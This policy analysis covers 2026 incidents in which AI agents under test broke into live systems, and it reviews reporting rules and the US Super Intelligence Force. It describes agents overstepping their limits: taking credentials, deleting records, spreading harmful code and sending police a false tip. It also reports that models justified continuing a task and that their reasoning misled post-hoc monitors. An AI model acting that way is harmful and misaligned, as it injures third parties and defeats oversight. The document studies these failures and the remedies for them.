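OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. It took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 put harmful code online, which ran on 15 outside machines within about an hour, and then entered a security company's database. An unreleased model got into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

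Anthropic told the companies on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it could reach at first had not noticed them. Anthropic's July account gives no date for notifying any government.

The first search also missed a case from January, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, the non-profit that was going to review the incidents. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

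On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a batch of lesser incidents, some on the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. On 18 July its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic told the police in the week of the disclosure, and they called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not consider them.

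Anthropic describes the impact as minimal, which seems right for the visa forms, but a false witness statement in a murder case could have done more harm if detectives had believed it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company found these incidents in late September, so the White House heard about them roughly two weeks later.

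Other developers have had similar incidents. Mynavi News reports that Google admitted in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a safety test in May, and that Meta had disclosed an intrusion by a model it was evaluating. On 4 August Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Unusually, a government body ran this test, so it did not have to wait for a company to report the incident.

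### The Indian cases

India first officially acknowledged the problem in CERT-In's advisory of 15 October. The agency had received several voluntary disclosures from AI developers whose systems had entered live Indian infrastructure during research and testing. The Indian Express describes two cases. In one, an agent working with information from an American company reached sensitive data at an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi, that had once done back-office work for that company. In the other, agents obtained an Indian business's important passwords. A senior official told the newspaper that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that most of the victims were in IT services and finance.

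No affected organisation had noticed the intrusions. CERT-In initially judged that the damage was relatively limited because the developers had raised the alarm in time. Outsiders cannot check this because CERT-In has not published when the intrusions happened or when it heard of them. Mint reports that the agency also withheld the names of the developers and the government bodies involved. The advisory also covered some attacks by criminals, and credited part of the discovery to CERT-In's own threat hunting. The threat hunting may have found the criminal attacks while the developers' reviews found the intrusions by agents, but CERT-In has not said so.

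### Rules written for victims

Most rules on reporting cyber attacks, including CERT-In's 2022 direction, put the duty on the organisation under attack. The EU's new reporting duty falls on the maker of the flawed product. These rules make sense against criminals, who can't be expected to report their own attacks. But when the intruder is a developer's AI agent, the developer is known, has a log of what the agent did, and is often the first to find out about the intrusion.

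A reporting duty on victims doesn't help if they don't notice the intrusion. In the table, only Hugging Face noticed, and it is an AI company with its own AI-based detection. Even victims who notice can be slow to report. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of the agency that received OpenAI's email. Of the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator between mid-2018 and mid-2025, it reported 117 (71 percent) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. OpenAI's 29 days were fairly quick by comparison. Australia's breach scheme also covers only personal information, so it probably did not require a report on the Medicare portal.

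This is worse when the developer is in another country. OpenAI is an American company, and its security team wrote to Services Australia as an outside researcher would. *Report a cyber security system risk*, the Services Australia policy behind the mailbox, invites people to report weaknesses in the agency's systems but excludes unlawful activity, so the mailbox was a poor place to admit to an intrusion. An agreed contact at the national cyber centre, staffed overnight, would have removed most of the last nine days at little cost and without any new law, though it would not have given Australia the power to make OpenAI hand over its logs.

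### What India, Britain and Australia have done

| Country | Who must report | What | To whom | Is it law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Organisations that deploy AI systems, public and private | Reportable AI-related security incidents, within six hours | CERT-In | The six-hour duty has applied since 2022; the AI guidelines date from November 2026 |
| Britain | Not settled; possibly only operators of essential services | Serious AI incidents and near misses | Not settled | No; ministers plan amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
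| Australia | Nobody new so far | – | – | No; the government plans an AI safety law for 2027 |

India has moved furthest, although mostly by applying an old rule to AI. The law firm JSA (2026) traces CERT-In's power to demand reports and issue directions to section 70B of the Information Technology Act. The November guidelines on auditing AI systems sort them into four levels of risk, according to the likely damage, how independently the system acts, the data involved and whether the harm is reversible. Riskier systems need deeper and more frequent audits. Organisations must also keep security logs for at least 180 days.

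The six-hour reporting period starts when an organisation notices an incident or is told of one, so the Indian victims, who had noticed nothing, did not have to report until somebody told them. The rule would have helped sooner if it had applied to the developers, but a laboratory testing an agent in California is not really deploying an AI system in India. Mint quotes policy experts who are unsure whether a penalty should fall on the company that made an agent, the team that ran it or both. AI companies also describe themselves as intermediaries, a status that shields firms in India from liability for what others do with their services, but that argument looks weak when the company itself was running the agent.

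The logging rule may matter more, because it lets a victim check a developer's account months later. It would cover a delay like the Medicare one, but not one as long as that after the January intrusion by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August, at least 182 days later.

Britain's plans are broader and vaguer. Narayan, the AI minister, said on 12 October that a serious attack like Australia's was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain, according to ITPro. He promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover "loss-of-control" risks, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and reviews of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI and society, replied that even incident reporting was only under consideration. She warned that any reporting requirement might apply only to the victims, the operators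 of essential services, and not to AI companies.

She is surely right about near misses. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, and with an AI agent it will usually happen inside the developer's own systems. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. No hospital or water company could have told the government about them. Ministers who want those reports have to ask the developers, most of which are American. Parliament could probably make reporting a condition of selling models in Britain, although that would not cover a model that a company only uses in-house.

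Businesses are divided. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who welcomes incident reporting but warns against "heavy-handed regulation". Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security thinks how well the scheme works depends on whom it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". He also wants companies to monitor their agents as they run, since a duty to report does little if a company discovers an incident months later.

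Australia has so far focused more on investigating than on passing laws. Its taskforce, announced on 25 September, is looking at why nobody detected the intrusion, how good the country's defences are and whether OpenAI committed a crime. Marles said the case "definitely does raise questions" about the last point. Australian law forbids breaking into computers, but such offences usually require intent, which would be hard to show when the instruction was to look up spending figures. The taskforce is also considering whether the law is suited to AI agents.

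Prosecution might also make the next case harder to discover. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing what it describes as billions of agent runs, and a company that expects charges has a reason not to run such a review. But a promise of leniency removes one of the few pressures on a company to contain its agents properly. American officials are weighing a similar trade-off in their talks on reporting standards and legal protection, according to CNA. One possible compromise is to give legal protection only to companies that report within a fixed time.

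Developers would object that early reports are often wrong, and Anthropic's experience supports them. In July it described its first three incidents as mainly operational failures in which the models believed their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing the task. But if Anthropic had waited for the better explanation, the victims would have gone another six weeks without knowing that somebody had their credentials. The EU's rule for product makers, which requires an early warning within a day and a full report later, would fit these cases well.

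If Australia had had such a rule for developers in June, with a report due at the national cyber centre within a day of discovery, the 92 days would have shrunk to about 55. For nearly all of those 55 days, OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion.

### Watching agents while they run

In August, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, responded to the incidents by asking developers for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for handling surprises. He said that spotting an incident once it is over "will not be enough" by itself.

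Both companies' accounts support him. OpenAI had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags anything dangerous, but was not using it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The company estimates its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day beforehand. Anthropic mostly checked a sample of its test records afterwards.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also locked away the research model that did most of the damage, tightened the isolation of its test systems, and clarified who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

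Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for the people who run them, which are set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should by default cut the test environment off from the internet and confirm this before each test. They should also check that the task is possible, because models that cannot finish a task tend to look for ways around it. Prompts should specify what the model must not touch. The old prompts only stated, wrongly, that the model had no internet access. A new filter blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they run, and alerts a person. Because of the incidents it disclosed in October, Anthropic also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

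Anthropic has tested some of these measures against its own incidents. The live filter reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but the monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. In a simulated repeat of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was a simulation.

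Governments have almost no part in these arrangements. OpenAI's August post sets out who inside the company must act on an alert, but does not commit the company to telling a government within any set time. The post appeared two weeks after the security team documented the Medicare intrusion but does not mention it. The outside checking has gone to non-profits. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic has given METR access to its staff and a wide range of transcripts for an initial eight weeks.

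## The Super Intelligence Force and the dispute over who should lead in the US

In the summer of 2026, AI companies investigated their own agents' break-ins and chose when to tell governments. The White House responded in the autumn. On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, has no seat, which security experts think is a mistake.

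### The September accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to have four layers of control.

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
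|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not break into systems |
| Internal checks | A separate company team | Confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls and monitoring work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all of the above |

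The outside audit is potentially the most useful layer, since Anthropic's first search missed its model's January intrusion. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. The auditor reports to the company's board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, and none of the quoted clauses provides for sharing the findings with a government or the public.

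The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A public promise still carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. That might include a company that claimed to have had audits it never commissioned.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder also attended the White House meeting, according to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), but neither company is among the six signatories. By mid-November Clayton was working with the signatories on common standards and had said that more companies might join, an official told Bloomberg, as reported by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026). The standards for the audits were therefore still unsettled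 six weeks after the signing.

### Four officials and a deadline

Trump named four leaders for the task force, and each already runs another part of the government.

| Official | Main post | What that post can do |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Direct the work of the intelligence agencies |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Under secretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon | Set the military's technology priorities |
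| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Investigate companies and take them to court over unfair or deceptive practices |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Recruit specialists for federal agencies |

According to Trump's announcement, which RedState reprints, the group coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, and public interest and religious groups. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. The announcement mentions no power to make rules, fine a company or stop a model's release. The group can call meetings, request studies and ask its members to use the powers of their own offices. For anything else, it has to persuade another agency or Congress.

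The Super Intelligence Force's role will be mainly advisory. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend how the federal government should respond. It will also review how companies report AI-related break-ins and how the government could respond better under existing law. The deadline falls between 1 and 12 February 2027, depending on whether the 120 days began with the announcement or the first meeting.

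At that first meeting, on 15 October, the group chose cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" as its subjects. According to NDTV, it commissioned a report on these and other concerns from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The group also planned a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection, to include the Justice Department and the FTC. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

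Clayton expects oversight to grow out of discussion with the companies. According to the Greek site InfoCom, he told the Wall Street Journal that this had happened in finance, where firms developed risk models together with the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator. The comparison is incomplete because a bank supervisor that distrusts a bank's model can make the bank hold more capital, while the task force has no similar sanction for an AI developer. Clayton also said the group would review current law and discuss possible action by Congress.

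Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment as a sign that the White House was taking the subject seriously, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. But he added, "We still do not know what authority this new role will have."

### Telling the government about break-ins

In its most concrete plan from the October meeting, the task force said it would create ways for AI developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Anthropic had already promised prompt notice of serious jailbreaks when it settled its dispute over export controls in June, so the plan would extend a similar arrangement to its competitors.

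Michael is negotiating the details with the companies. On 12 November he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA. Officials had not yet announced how quickly a company must report, what counts as an incident, or which office would receive reports at night.

A fixed contact in Washington would do little to help foreign victims. If an AI agent from an American developer broke into another Australian government system, the developer would notify the US government, and the Australian government would find out only if American officials passed the message on. The simplest remedy would be for developers to notify the victim's national cyber centre at the same time.

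### A warning in October, relief in November

In October the task force warned AI developers to report and deal with security incidents or face unspecified consequences. On 12 November it urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. The Bloomberg report presents this as a switch from threatening AI companies to offering them incentives.

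Accounts differ on who the liability relief is for. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, says it is for companies that voluntarily report AI-driven attacks they suffer, or vulnerabilities, in good faith. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, says it covers AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. The task force's statement, quoted in Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, supports the first reading. It describes organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which sounds like hospitals or banks. CNA's report also supports this reading, since it treats the relief for infrastructure operators separately from Michael's standards for developers.

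If so, the two messages conflict less than they seem to, because the warning was for companies that build the models and the relief is for companies the models attack. The difference matters because a hospital that met last year's security standard may have done nothing wrong, while a developer whose agent escaped from a test at least failed to contain it.

The case for relief is that regulators judge victims by standards written before 2026, and lawyers who expect a fine will advise their clients to say little, even though early reports can help protect the next victim. The task force also wants clearer reporting rules with less duplication, which would help even companies that don't fear prosecution. One objection is that a company with weak passwords and long-unpatched software could blame AI, file a report and escape a penalty it deserved. Agencies would have to check whether the attack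 really beat reasonable defences, which would make relief less certain.

A threat is easiest to justify against developers, because some waited months to tell anyone about their agents' break-ins. CNA notes that independent researchers found some of the break-ins before the companies disclosed them. But a threat with unspecified consequences is easy to ignore and, like prosecution, may discourage companies from searching their old records.

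The incentives can be written as a simple rule. A company that cares only about cost will report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being found out

The table uses invented numbers. A company that reports an incident loses 10 units, 6 from penalties and 4 from reputational damage. If somebody else exposes the incident, the company loses 30 units, and a threat doubles that to 60. The chance of discovery is initially 10 percent.

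| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 3 | No |
| Relief only | 4 | 3 | No |
| Threat only | 10 | 6 | No |
| Relief and threat | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Neither, but a 40 percent chance of discovery | 10 | 12 | Yes |

With other numbers, one policy alone would be enough. But relief and threats can reinforce each other, and a higher chance of discovery can replace both. The accord's outside auditors could raise that chance considerably if they reported to the government instead of the board.

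Nobody has directly tested which approach produces more reports, and the evidence is mixed. Companies left the government's automated sharing scheme despite its legal protection, and Services Australia was slow to report its data breaches despite a legal duty to do so. The disclosures of summer 2026 came before either of the task force's messages. Anthropic started searching its records because OpenAI had gone public, which suggests that fear of being exposed next had some effect.

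The November proposal is also only a recommendation, so each regulator can decide how far to follow it. It would not stop state authorities or customers from suing, and the 2015 information-sharing Act only partly prevents such lawsuits.

### How much of CISA is left

CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. About 600 of them took a buyout offer, and an internal memo said virtually all senior officials had left. Some of those who stayed reportedly moved to immigration enforcement. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the agency from 3,732 posts to 2,649. Officials defended the cuts partly by accusing CISA of censorship in its work on misinformation.

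CISA also stopped funding external election-security programmes and largely ended its support for state and local election officials. Those officials work for the same governments that run many water systems and public hospitals, so CISA probably lost contacts it now needs.

Nick Andersen, then a new senior official at CISA and now its acting director, argued in September 2025 that the agency still worked well. It had by then lost more than a thousand staff and almost $500 million, according to SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*. A former official told Axios that with hundreds fewer people, "we are undoubtedly doing less". In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, came close to conceding this, saying CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and might take a year to hire them.

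Rebuilding has been slow. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 25 November, the White House said it had waived hiring limits for CISA, which had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. If the 400 arrive and nobody leaves, the agency will still be about 400 to 600 people short of that level, depending on whether the 1,000 figure already reflects the first 200 hires.

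### Civilian or intelligence leadership

The day after Trump announced the task force, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. Four weeks later, CISA was still absent. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators without the agency. Bloomberg's account of the 12 November meeting lists the commerce secretary, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director among those present, but nobody from CISA.

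Critics base their case on CISA's daily contact with operators and software makers. A water utility's engineer has no security clearance and has probably never dealt with the Director of National Intelligence. Warnings from a classified system must be cleared for release before they reach the engineer, which takes time. Intelligence agencies can also use unpatched flaws, so a software maker may hesitate to report one to them.

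Supporters of intelligence leadership can point to advantages that CISA lacks. The best information about which foreign hackers are preparing to attack comes from secret sources, and the NSA already decides which models the June executive order covers. The labs have been dealing with the security agencies since the spring. A chair who answers directly to the president can bring together the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the FTC, which an agency inside the Department of Homeland Security would struggle to do. Clayton also has experience making companies disclose bad news, having run the securities regulator in Trump's first term.

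The other Five Eyes centres all belong to intelligence agencies, which weakens the argument that an intelligence agency cannot work with hospitals. But Britain's NCSC can promise victims that it is not a regulator, while the American task force includes a regulator's chairman among its leaders and has planned a law enforcement committee. Even if the November proposal seems generous, a company might reasonably want a lawyer present when reporting to the task force.

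Clayton's leadership is therefore easier to defend than CISA's absence. CISA could join the group without Clayton giving up the chair, and it would bring someone who knows how long a small utility takes to patch a pump controller. The agency still takes part elsewhere, as in October's joint guidance on AI agents. The White House evidently values its work, so it is harder to see why the agency has no part in planning the next steps.

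### The November reshuffle

Clayton's role grew in late November. On 19 November the White House removed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had carried out the June executive order. Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had reportedly argued that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, adds that Cairncross had clashed with colleagues and industry over how to oversee the leading AI models.

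Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former corporate security executive, to succeed him. She was initially meant to run the office on an acting basis. Days later, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Clayton would run it until the Senate confirmed her, with Davies as his adviser. Clayton now heads the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. That office had only a few dozen staff in July, when *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (from the newsletter horizonlaunchpad) noted that some of its AI specialists had recently left.

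The change came during a run of outages, including a nationwide halt to flights on 13 November. The Wall Street Journal article attributes outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies to patches for flaws that AI had found. Clayton told Congress that the outages appeared to come from unrelated technical problems and system upgrades, with no sign of a coordinated attack. The two explanations overlap, because installing a patch is an upgrade. If the Journal is right, operators need help deciding which patches can wait for a quiet night, and CISA's staff are better placed to provide it than an intelligence chief.

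CISA has no permanent director to argue for that role. At his confirmation hearing on 19 November, Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, refused to say who won the 2020 presidential election and denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. Two senators, one from each party, have said they will stop the Senate from confirming him as part of a group of nominees.

On 25 November the White House announced that it would move its cyber policy and operations teams, including the national cyber director's office, under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. It gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reports calls for closer cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure operators at a 1 December panel in Washington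 that included OpenAI and the cable company Comcast. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so they may decide whether to confirm Davies at about the time the task force's recommendations are due.
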